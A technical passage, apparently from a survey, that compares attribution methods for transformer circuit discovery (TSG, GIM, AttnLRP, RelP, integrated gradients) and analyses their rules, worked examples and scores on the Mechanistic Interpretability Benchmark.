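The rule is strict enough that the count leaves out some heads that copy the same information from two positions while attending slightly to something else. The example with weights (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) would fail the third test, because the third weight also exceeds 0.01 and its *g* of 0 brings the ratio to 0.71. With a third weight of 0.008, the head would pass.

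In other respects, the rule is loose. It doesn't check that the weights above 0.01 add up to nearly one, so a head could pass with two weights of 0.02 and the other 96% of its attention spread thinly over the prompt. Removing one of the two scores would move most of its weight to positions outside the pair, and the proposition wouldn't apply. The ratio in the third test is also negative whenever the mean of *g* is negative, so unless the software takes the ratio's absolute value, any such *g* passes, however much its values differ.

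Llama-3.2 1B has 512 attention heads, and inputs from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, average 336 tokens. That makes about 172,000 attention vectors per input, so 1,200 cases would be 0.7% of them and 65 would be 0.04%. But most attention vectors have little influence on the output, and the first test removes many of these, so a more useful figure would be the share of vectors passing the first test that also pass the other two. The counts do show that the pattern also occurs outside constructed examples.

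Edin and colleagues then removed the two largest attention scores in each vector, first one at a time and then together. For Llama-3.2 1B on FEVER, removing both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, and they report similar results for other Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. TSG gave the scores with strong self-repair larger gradients than ordinary backpropagation did. In a test with three scores in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B, TSG was closer to the effect of removing all three together than either the plain gradient or the sum of the separate effects.

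They also tried limits of 0.05 and 0.2 for the ratio in the third test. A higher limit admitted more vectors, and the additional ones showed less self-repair. The theory predicts this, because the positions in these vectors hold less similar information.

Part of the result is unsurprising given the selection. If the important positions have nearly the same *g* and hold most of the attention, removing one of them can't change much. The effect of removing them together is more informative because it depends on what the remaining positions contain. If those held the same information too, even removing the important positions together would have little effect.

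### A local measurement

Edin and colleagues measured these effects locally, according to an earlier version of their paper. After removing an attention score, they recomputed the softmax and recorded the change in the sum of *gₖsₖ*, with *g* fixed at its value from the unaltered run. They didn't run the rest of the model, because other components might compensate for the removal. The current version, which has the thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1, doesn't specify whether they measured the effects this way.

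The local measure isolates the effect of the softmax, and in the three-position examples it equals the true change in the output. In a full model it is only an estimate, because removing both scores can change a head's output a great deal, and the fixed *g* extrapolates linearly from that change through all the later layers. A backup head could restore the information, for example, and the model's final output would then change less than estimated. The evidence therefore supports the claim that softmax hides the joint effect of two scores on a head's output, but it doesn't establish how much of that effect reaches the model's answer.

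One could test this by removing the two scores separately and together in the full model, then comparing the changes in the logit. Repeating the removals with all later attention patterns and normalization factors frozen would show how much of the difference comes from later components.

### Which scores should share the credit

A small gradient is not an error if a user wants to predict the effect of changing one attention score. Using TSG therefore requires a reason to divide the joint effect among the positions instead.

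Edin and colleagues base this argument on Pearl's firing squad example, in which both soldiers are responsible for the death although neither shot was necessary. They argue by analogy that an attention score deserves credit if it was contributing before any intervention, even if another position would have supplied the same information in its place.

By the same principle, Edin and colleagues argue that a component that starts to contribute only after another one fails should receive no credit for the model's original output. They give the example of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, who was shot dead in Sarajevo in 1914. Had nobody shot him, he might have died of cancer later, but nobody would list cancer as a cause of his actual death. They apply this reasoning to backup heads and to attention positions that gain weight only after something else is removed.

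TSG only partly preserves this distinction. Let the weights be (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the values (1, 1, 0). The first position supplies nearly all of the output, while the second contributes little but would supply 0.5 if the first score were removed. The plain gradient of the first score is 98 times that of the second, in proportion to their weights. After flattening at *T* = 2, it is only 9.9 times as large, and at a very high temperature the two are nearly equal. TSG raises the gradients of positions that contributed to the output, but it raises those of backup positions by a larger factor.

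In an experiment, the right target still depends on which scores the intervention changes. Edin and colleagues concede that TSG assumes the intervention changes all the interacting attention scores together. This assumption is reasonable for a component that writes to the query, since the query enters every score at that position. It is also reasonable for a component that writes to the keys of both copies of "wonderful", if the experiment removes the component's output at every position at once, as many circuit experiments do.

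The assumption fails if the experiment changes only one of the two keys. For example, replacing the first "wonderful" with a neutral word leaves the second one's key intact. That key still draws the head's attention, so TSG's score for the first key greatly overstates its individual effect. If a later step replaces the second word as well, their joint effect becomes relevant. A score computed in a single backward pass is used for both steps, although the loss it should match depends on which words have already been replaced.

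## Complete backward passes compared: GIM, AttnLRP and RelP

A complete backward pass needs a rule for every operation in the transformer. GIM has special rules for softmax, products and normalization layers, and uses the ordinary gradient everywhere else. AttnLRP and RelP are similar but use different rules, mainly in attention and at the MLP's nonlinear function. All three methods run only one backward pass, so they take about the same amount of computation, but they can rank the same components very differently.

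### The GIM algorithm

Edin and colleagues first published GIM in May 2025 as *GIM: Improved Interpretability for Large Language Models*. They later retitled the paper to focus on circuit localization, the search for the components and connections responsible for a behaviour. To score connections, GIM takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save every component's output *ũᵢ*.
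2. Run the model on the actual prompt and save every output *uᵢ* and the scaling factor σ of every normalization layer.
3. Start the backward pass at the model output *z* and work from the last layer to the first.
4. At each normalization layer, divide the gradient by the saved σ and ignore the effect of the stream on σ.
5. At each gated MLP, halve the gradient where the gate multiplies the projection.
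6. In each attention head, halve the gradient where weights multiply values. Pass the weights' share through a softmax recomputed at temperature 2, then halve it again where queries multiply keys.
7. Score each edge as (*uᵢ* − *ũᵢ*) · ∂*z*/∂*hⱼ*, using the modified gradient.

The last step uses the edge attribution patching (EAP) formula, so GIM changes only the gradient that enters it. For tokens, GIM continues the same backward pass down to the embeddings and scores token *i* as (*eᵢ* − *ẽ*) · ∂*z*/∂*eᵢ*, where *eᵢ* is the token's embedding and *ẽ* is the embedding of a blank space. This version needs no counterfactual run.

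GIM takes only slightly more computation than plain EAP, because it adds only saving σ and recomputing the softmax. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, both methods take the equivalent of four forward passes per pair of prompts. EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over *m* blends of the two prompts, takes 3*m* + 1, or 16 for *m* = 5 and 31 for *m* = 10. For token attribution, GIM takes the equivalent of three forward passes and integrated gradients (IG) takes 3*m*. In Edin and colleagues' circuit experiments, IG took about half a day per dataset on one A100 GPU.

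### Layer-wise relevance propagation

AttnLRP, RelP and two of GIM's three corrections come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to measure how much each pixel contributes to the prediction of an image classifier. Its conservation principle requires the credits R at each layer to add up to the model's output *z*:

Σᵢ Rᵢ (earlier layer) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (later layer) = z

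Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 4, with learned weights 3 and 1. The inputs contribute 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × 4 = 4, which add up to 10. If the neuron receives a credit of 5, LRP's basic rule divides it in proportion to these contributions, so the first input gets 3 and the second gets 2.

The same result can be calculated with propagation coefficients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write the credit of an activation *aᵢ* as *aᵢρᵢ*, where *ρᵢ* is its propagation coefficient. The neuron's coefficient is 5/10 = 0.5. Multiplying it by the weights gives the inputs coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5, so their credits are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 4 × 0.5 = 2. Backpropagation also multiplies by the weights, so for a linear layer the basic rule is identical to gradient times input. LRP also has variants for linear layers that suppress small contributions or favour positive ones, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used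 the basic rule.

LRP therefore needs special rules only where the model is nonlinear, and programmers can write most of these by holding some quantity constant. Deep-learning software has a function for this, called detach in PyTorch, which returns the same number but blocks the gradient. With const(·) for a detached quantity, the rewritten operations are:

- Normalization: *x* / const(σ)
- SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's MLPs: *x* · const(sigmoid(*x*))
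- Attention with frozen weights: Σ const(*sₖ*) · *vₖ*
- Halving at a product: ½*ab* + ½const(*ab*)

The model's output stays the same, and ordinary backpropagation through the rewritten model produces the LRP coefficients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form to explain a transformer trained for forecasting, and describes the result as equivalent to a standard version of LRP, up to a rescaling of each layer.

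*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) adapted LRP to the transformer to find which attention heads mattered, and stopped the backward pass at their layer. Ali and colleagues' TransformerLRP (2022) continued to the input, holding σ and the attention weights constant. But early implementations had no LRP rule for the nonlinear function in the MLP, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. AttnLRP (2024) added one and sent credit through softmax to the queries and keys.

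RelP (relevance patching), which Nanda co-authored, followed in August 2025. It replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP coefficients, so its scores also depend on the difference between two prompts.

### The rules side by side

RelP exists in two versions. The published rules freeze the attention weights, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left out that rule in their experiments and used the ordinary gradient throughout attention. Arora and colleagues later compared both versions, under the names RelP and RelP+QK.

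| Operation | TransformerLRP | RelP, published rules | RelP, as tested | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | σ constant | σ constant | σ constant | σ constant | σ constant |
| Attention weights × values | Weights constant | Weights constant | Plain gradient | Halved | Halved |
| Softmax | No credit | No credit | Plain gradient | Plain gradient | Gradient at temperature 2 |
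| Queries × keys | No credit | No credit | Plain gradient | Halved | Halved |
| Gate × projection | Plain gradient | Halved | Halved | Halved | Halved |
| Nonlinear function in the MLP | Plain gradient | Identity rule | Identity rule | Identity rule | Plain gradient |

GIM and AttnLRP differ in only two rows. If GIM used a temperature of 1 and adopted the identity rule, it would be AttnLRP.

The identity rule passes all the credit for a nonlinear function's output to its input. It replaces the function's slope at *x* with its output divided by *x*, which is the average slope between 0 and *x*. For SiLU, this ratio is always between 0 and 1, while the slope can be slightly negative or above 1.

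The identity rule is exact if the counterfactual input is 0, and it can also be more accurate than the plain gradient for other counterfactuals. If the input to SiLU falls from 1 to −1, the output falls by 1.00. The plain gradient estimates a fall of 1.86, and the identity rule estimates 1.46. If the input rises from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1.00, and the estimates are 0.14 and 0.54. For a small enough change, the plain gradient is more accurate because the slope barely changes between the two inputs.

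### Credit through queries and keys

Freezing the attention weights removes all credit for determining where a head attends, so components that write only to a head's queries or keys get no credit through that head, however much the output depends on them. Edin and colleagues reject freezing for this reason. The alternatives give these components credit, but they have to propagate it through softmax, where it is hard to conserve.

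In this example, an attention head has a query of 1, keys of (3.2, 3.2, 0.01) and values of (1, 1, 0). Its attention weights are (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and its output is 0.98. The table shows how each method divides the output when every counterfactual is zero. The last row gives the Shapley value for switching on the values, the query and the keys.

| Method | Values | Query | Keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
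| RelP, as tested | 0.98 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 1.11 |
| RelP, published rules, and TransformerLRP | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| AttnLRP | 0.49 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.52 |
| GIM | 0.49 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.62 |
| RelP+Shapley | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.98 |
| Shapley value | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

In AttnLRP, half of the output's credit reaches the attention weights, but almost all of that half is lost in the softmax, which is nearly flat for these scores. GIM uses a higher temperature, so more of the credit passes through. Both methods give the value vectors less than their Shapley value because splitting the credit in half does not account for the uniform attention that remains when the query or the keys are removed.

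RelP+Shapley is an experiment by Arora and colleagues. Despite its name, it doesn't produce the Shapley value of the whole head. It halves the credit at both attention products, as AttnLRP does, but uses a softmax rule that conserves the total. The rule adds up the credit that reaches all the weights and gives each attention score a share equal to its weight:

credit for score aⱼ = sⱼ × (total credit of all the weights)

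The query's share in the example is plausible, but the rule doesn't account for what each position contributes. A head with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and values of (0, 10) has an output of 1. The rule assigns 90% of the credit to the first score, even though attending more to that position would lower the output, which makes the ordinary gradient for that score negative.

Scores near zero are also a problem, because the rule divides each share by its attention score to get a propagation coefficient, which can then become very large. In the three-position example, the uninformative third score has a coefficient 13 times as large as that of either informative score. If a counterfactual prompt changes the third key from 0.01 to 1, the output falls by 0.03, but the rule predicts a rise of 0.49. Adding the same number to every score would also change all the coefficients, even though the attention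 weights would stay the same.

### Conservation and faithfulness

Of the methods compared, only RelP with frozen attention weights and RelP+Shapley aim to conserve credit at every operation. TransformerLRP conserves it in attention and normalization but not at the nonlinear function in the MLP. AttnLRP loses or gains credit at softmax, and GIM does so at both softmax and the nonlinear function. Even the conserving methods lose some credit in models such as GPT-2, whose layers add learned constants called biases. A bias contributes to the output, but gradient times input doesn't assign that contribution to any input.

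Conservation also holds only when the counterfactual is zero. In circuit experiments, the counterfactual usually comes from a second prompt, so the coefficients multiply the difference between two activations. The scores need not add up to *z* or to the change in *z* between the prompts.

A failure of conservation can reveal a real error. The plain gradient's scores add up to almost zero at a normalization layer, and Ali and colleagues' correction for this made word scores more faithful. But scores can have the correct total and still divide it wrongly. A rule that gave the first token all the credit would conserve the total. The same problem arises with a real rule. In You and colleagues' product of three numbers, halving always keeps the total but divides the credit differently depending on the order of multiplication.

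The comparison by Arora and colleagues supports this conclusion for whole components. They measured how much of a model's behaviour is preserved by circuits of different sizes, with higher scores being better. The two conserving methods, RelP+Shapley and RelP, averaged 0.56 and 0.72, while RelP+QK averaged 0.85, GIM 1.31 and AttnLRP 1.32. Unfreezing the attention weights therefore improved the average even though it broke conservation. However, RelP+Shapley scored poorly because of flaws in its softmax rule, not because it conserves relevance, so a better conserving rule might do well.

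### Implementations that share a name

Two programs that implement GIM can give different scores. Arora and colleagues write its softmax as

pₖ + const(sₖ − pₖ)

where *sₖ* are the actual weights and *pₖ* the weights at temperature 2. The sum equals *sₖ* on the forward pass but has the gradient of *pₖ*. If the software differentiates this expression as written, the result includes the factor of 1/*T*, here ½, that PyHealth's implementation leaves out. The factor applies once per softmax, so it lowers the scores of components that act through queries and keys relative to those that act through values. It can therefore change which components enter a circuit.

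PyHealth also treats the mean in LayerNorm as a constant, along with the variance. RelP's rule freezes only the variance and still backpropagates through the subtraction of the mean. The difference matters when a component adds the same number to every entry of the stream. LayerNorm removes this shift, but if the mean is frozen, the component can still receive attribution for it. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract a mean, so the difference doesn't affect them.

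PyHealth's version works with transformers and with StageNet, a recurrent model. It omits the rule for gates because PyHealth's own MLPs have no gates, so it would need an additional rule for a Llama model. Edin and colleagues distribute their own package for language models, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues have published RelP's code. AttnLRP had no implementation for Gemma when Edin and colleagues ran their token experiments, so their comparison lacks AttnLRP scores for Gemma. Arora and colleagues have since run AttnLRP on Gemma-2 2B by rewriting the operations with detached quantities.

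Such rewriting takes work for every new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a more general program that applies LRP to the graph of basic operations that the software records on the forward pass. It starts at the output and passes on an operation's credit once all the operations that use its result have sent their credit back. Where it can't yet divide the credit, it saves the operation and its rule for later.

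### RelP's own tests

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested whether RelP predicts the effect of patching one component at a time. They used 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts built from three sentence templates. The second prompt in each pair swapped the two names, and *z* was the logit difference between the two possible answers. They scored the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, then correlated these scores with the results of activation patching. Each cell in the table gives the correlation for plain attribution patching first, then for RelP.

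| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.67 → 0.88 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.74 → 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.73 → 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.70 → 0.87 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.68 → 0.92 |
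| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.23 → 0.55 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.39 → 0.77 |

RelP had a higher correlation than the plain gradient in 23 of 24 comparisons, all but the one for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. Its advantage was largest on MLP outputs and smallest on attention outputs, where the plain gradient usually did well already. For Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's highest correlation was 0.62, so the evidence for RelP in larger models is weaker than the GPT-2 results suggest.

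Correlation is sensitive to large errors, so a few of them may account for some of the plain gradient's lowest correlations. In GPT-2 Small, the plain gradient is inaccurate for the first MLP, which acts as a kind of second embedding, while RelP's scores for it are much closer to the patching results. Correlation is also unaffected by errors that multiply every score by the same number. A correlation of 0.99 means that the scores are nearly proportional to the measured effects, but they could all be twice too large.

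The GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gates, so RelP as tested on them differs from the plain gradient in only two rules, the constant σ and the identity rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test the two separately. They cite Nanda's view that LayerNorm causes much of the error in the residual stream, which would suggest that the gain comes largely from the constant σ. But Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 did not make attribution patching significantly more accurate. If that finding carries over to this task, the identity rule probably accounts for much of the gain. Testing each rule alone would settle the question and take little computation.

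RelP predicts single effects well, but Zhang and Wang found that GIM predicted them worse than the plain gradient did on GPT-2. RelP and GIM both hold σ constant, so the cause may be one of the rules that differ, either GIM's halving and flatter softmax in attention or its lack of the identity rule. However, Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors for the most important components, and a correlation can miss such errors.

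Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with IG on circuits, where many parts change together. The task for the model, Pythia-70M, was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned patterns, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons. The researchers selected circuits using 300 examples and tested them on 100 others, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. They left the first third of the model's layers out of the test because early components often respond to particular words that may not recur in new examples.

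RelP's circuits preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found with IG, which used ten interpolation points and so needed about ten times as many backward passes. About 100 features preserved most of the performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. RelP did somewhat better than IG for the neuron circuits. It also did better for feature circuits that left out the autoencoders' error terms for attention and the MLPs. Pythia-70M has no gates and the experiment didn't freeze attention weights, so these results support the constant σ and the identity rule together but don't test RelP's other rules.

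## Tests on circuits: the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers long tested each new attribution method on tasks and measures they chose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit localization track keeps the components or connections that a method scores highest and replaces all the others at once with counterfactual values. Because so many parts change together, the test should favour methods that estimate joint effects, as GIM does.

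### Models, tasks and counterfactual prompts

MIB has four tasks and four main models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It tests most models on only some of the tasks, because there is little point in looking for the circuit behind an ability that a model lacks. GPT-2, for example, answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and is tested only on the indirect-object task.

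| Task | Example | Models | Public test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | All four | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama | 1,000 each for addition and subtraction |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered colours | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 50 |
| ARC (AI2 Reasoning Challenge) | Grade-school science questions with four options | Easy: Gemma and Llama. Challenge: Llama | 1,188 easy, 586 challenge |

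The benchmark pairs every prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt. For a multiple-choice question, the counterfactual may list the same options in a different order, so that another letter is correct. Mueller and colleagues fix the pairs because the counterfactual partly defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, for example, the circuit only has to rank the indirect object above a random name.

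Researchers can develop methods on the public data, then submit their circuits to an online leaderboard that tests them on a private set. For the indirect-object task, the private set has names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data, so a circuit that works only for particular names would do worse on it.

Nobody knows the true circuits of the four models, so MIB scores a circuit by how the model behaves when only the circuit keeps its actual values and the rest are replaced. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, to check directly whether a method finds the right connections.

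### CPR and CMD

Let *z* be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's answer. MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit as

*f* = (*z* of the circuit − *z* of the empty circuit) / (*z* of the full model − *z* of the empty circuit)

In the empty circuit, every component has its counterfactual value, so the model gives the counterfactual answer and *z* is usually negative. Suppose *z* is −3 for the empty circuit and 5 for the full model. A circuit with *z* = 3 has a faithfulness of 6/8 = 0.75. A circuit with *z* = 7 has a faithfulness of 1.25, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that lower the correct answer's logit.

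MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The values below are invented to show the calculation.

| Share of connections kept | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. Between 20% and 50%, for instance, the curve averages 1.3 over a width of 0.3, which adds 0.39. The areas of all nine intervals add up to a CPR of 1.18. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. For this curve it is 0.22.

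*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used MIB, recommends the CPR measure for finding the components that help a model do a task, and the CMD measure for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance. It also explains how to measure the size of circuits made of different parts on one scale. Keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections, and keeping one of the *d* numbers in its output counts as 1/*d* of that.

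For comparison, a random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75, because its faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit contains about half of the connections and then rises to 1. A set of circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A CPR above 1 therefore means some of the circuits favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. On the same circuits, CMD must be at least CPR minus 1, because deviations in faithfulness above and below 1 both add to CMD but partly cancel in CPR.

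### GIM's results on connections

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the public test sets with the softmax temperature of 2 they had chosen in token experiments, without tuning it to MIB. The table compares GIM with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses the plain gradient, and EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts.

| Task and model | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: GIM | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG | CMD: GIM |
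|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Qwen | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Gemma | 1.29 | 3.20 | 3.54 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.85 | 2.08 | 2.54 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
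| Multiple choice, Gemma | 1.49 | 1.64 | 2.52 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.65 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | 1.08 | 1.53 | 2.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy, Llama | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.65 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.93 | 1.56 | 2.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

On CPR, GIM beats both methods in every row. A random ranking averages 0.27, and a version of EAP-IG that blends component outputs instead of embeddings averages 1.30. Edin and colleagues write that GIM's gains are particularly large on multi-step reasoning tasks, such as arithmetic and ARC. Their numbers support this for ARC but not for arithmetic, where GIM's lead over EAP-IG is only 0.10, the smallest in the table. The largest lead is 1.31, for Qwen on multiple choice, but that comparison uses only 50 test questions.

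GIM has the best CPR score in every case except GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, where patching each connection one at a time scores 2.30 and GIM scores 2.24. But on Qwen, patching scores only 1.21 on the indirect-object task and 0.85 on multiple choice, far below GIM's 2.02 and 2.47. Patching measures individual effects exactly, so errors in a gradient estimate can't explain its low scores on Qwen. This suggests that accurate individual effects don't always produce a good circuit, which is the main argument for methods like GIM.

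GIM loses its advantage on CMD, where it ties with EAP-IG on average and barely differs from plain EAP. Averaging the rounded scores in the table gives 0.074 for GIM and 0.075 for EAP, so the apparent gap between 0.07 and 0.08 comes from rounding. GIM does worse than EAP on multiple choice for Qwen and Llama and on ARC Easy for Llama.

### Do signs explain the difference?

Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM better distinguishes components that raise *z* from those that lower it. To calculate CPR, they rank connections by their signed scores, so connections with the most negative scores enter the circuit last. For CMD, they follow Mueller and colleagues in ranking by absolute value, which discards the sign.

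Suppose a model has three parts that contribute 6, 3 and −4 to *z*, for a total of 5, and that the empty circuit has *z* = 0.

| Ranking | Faithfulness with one part | With two parts | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| By signed score: 6, 3, −4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| By absolute score: 6, −4, 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

If a method estimates the −4 as +4, its signed ranking becomes the one in the second row, and its average faithfulness falls from 1.33 to 0.87. Its ranking by absolute value stays the same, so a mistaken sign affects CPR but not CMD.

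The results for EAP support this explanation. Its CPR and CMD use the same scores, so their circuits differ only in where they place the connections with negative scores. For Qwen on the indirect-object task, EAP's CPR of 0.26 is no better than random, but its CMD of 0.15 is far better than the 0.69 for a random ranking. For Llama on arithmetic, its CPR is only 0.55, but its CMD is 0.01, which is almost perfect. In these cases, EAP evidently finds the important connections but gives some of them the wrong sign, so they enter the CPR circuits too late. GIM's CPR on the same two tests is 2.02 and 1.09, so it must avoid many of these errors.

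Signs alone don't explain why GIM has a worse CMD than EAP on some multiple-choice tasks. Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding negative components, because adding these components to a circuit lowers its faithfulness. That can happen, but leaving out a negative component can also move a circuit away from the full model. In the three-part example, circuits ranked by absolute value are closer to the full model overall (distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0) than circuits ranked by signed value (0.2, 0.8 and 0). GIM may misjudge the size of some effects on these tasks. One could test this by combining EAP's absolute scores with GIM's signs, and GIM's absolute scores with EAP's signs. If signs are the main cause of GIM's lead, the circuits with GIM's signs should have the higher CPR.

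Since CPR and CMD use different rankings, GIM's two averages describe different circuits. The circuits behind its CPR of 2.13 must have a CMD of at least 1.13, well above GIM's CMD score of 0.07. They isolate connections that favour the correct answer well, but they exaggerate the model's preference for it. By contrast, UGS, a method that learns which connections to keep, has a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03 for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, so its circuits behave almost exactly like the model. It still ranks below EAP on CPR, where EAP scores 1.20.

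How well RelP performs also depends on the measure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applied RelP's rules to MIB's integrated-gradients baselines for Llama. Compared with the methods from the original MIB paper, RelP had the best CMD on three of the five tasks and the second best on the other two. But when Arora and colleagues ranked whole components by RelP's signed scores, its CPR on arithmetic was about 0.35, close to random. The two tests differ in more than their measure, since the first ranked connections and the second ranked components.

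### Two flaws in CPR and an alternative

Arora and colleagues criticize CPR for two reasons. First, faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can hide poor values at others. Second, CPR weights each size interval by its width, so large circuits dominate the area. In the invented curve above, circuits with more than 20% of the connections contribute 0.99 of the total area of 1.18, while those with less than 1% contribute 0.003. Small circuits therefore hardly affect CPR, although they are the ones a researcher could hope to study in detail.

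Arora and colleagues propose compactness as an alternative. It is the share of prompts on which the correct answer still has a higher logit than the counterfactual answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The ranges from 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and 10% to 100% therefore count equally. Circuits with less than 1% of the parts get a third of the weight, compared with under 1% in CPR, and circuits with more than half of the parts get 10%, compared with 50%.

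Compactness cannot exceed 1, so a circuit gains nothing by making the right answer win by a larger margin. If two circuits both favour the right answer, they score the same even if one matches the model's logit difference and the other's is five times as large. Of the three measures, only CMD detects this exaggeration. Compactness also misses partial effects too small to change which answer wins.

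### A new comparison on whole components

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues published a wider comparison. They tuned and reran the gradient methods and included AttnLRP and RelP, which Edin and colleagues had not tested on circuits. The table gives averages over MIB's 12 combinations of model and task. The scores are for ranking whole attention heads and MLP blocks on the validation set, so they aren't directly comparable with GIM's 2.13, which is for connections on the public test set.

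| Method | CPR | Compactness | Passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100–1,000 backward |
| RelP, attention weights frozen | 0.72 | 0.26 | 100–1,000 backward |
| RelP, plain gradient in attention | 0.85 | 0.29 | 100–1,000 backward |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 100–1,000 backward |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 | 100–1,000 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 | 0.29 | 500–5,000 backward |
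| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000–10,000 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 30 points | 1.29 | 0.46 | 3,000–30,000 backward |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 | 100–1,000 backward |
| Ablating one component at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 | 63,000–144,000 forward |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 backward |

GIM is far better than the plain gradient on this benchmark, but it no longer leads the other corrected methods. Integrated gradients (IG) matches GIM when it uses ten points on its path instead of five. Expected gradients does equally well and needs only one backward pass per example, because it picks one random point on the path for each example and averages over the dataset. Both methods score slightly better than GIM on compactness.

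For connections, extra points help much less. EAP-IG's average CPR on the validation set rises only from 1.56 to 1.61 with ten points, so poor tuning of IG probably doesn't explain GIM's lead in Edin and colleagues' results. Arora and colleagues did not run GIM or AttnLRP on connections, so we don't know whether GIM would beat AttnLRP there.

The only difference between AttnLRP and RelP with the plain gradient in attention is that AttnLRP halves the gradient at the two attention products. In the table, this raises the average CPR from 0.85 to 1.32. Over three-quarters of the gain comes from four tests in which RelP was close to random: the indirect-object task for Qwen and Llama, and addition and subtraction for Llama. On the indirect-object task for GPT-2 and Gemma, halving slightly lowers CPR. Halving seems to prevent severe failures more than it improves rankings that were already good.

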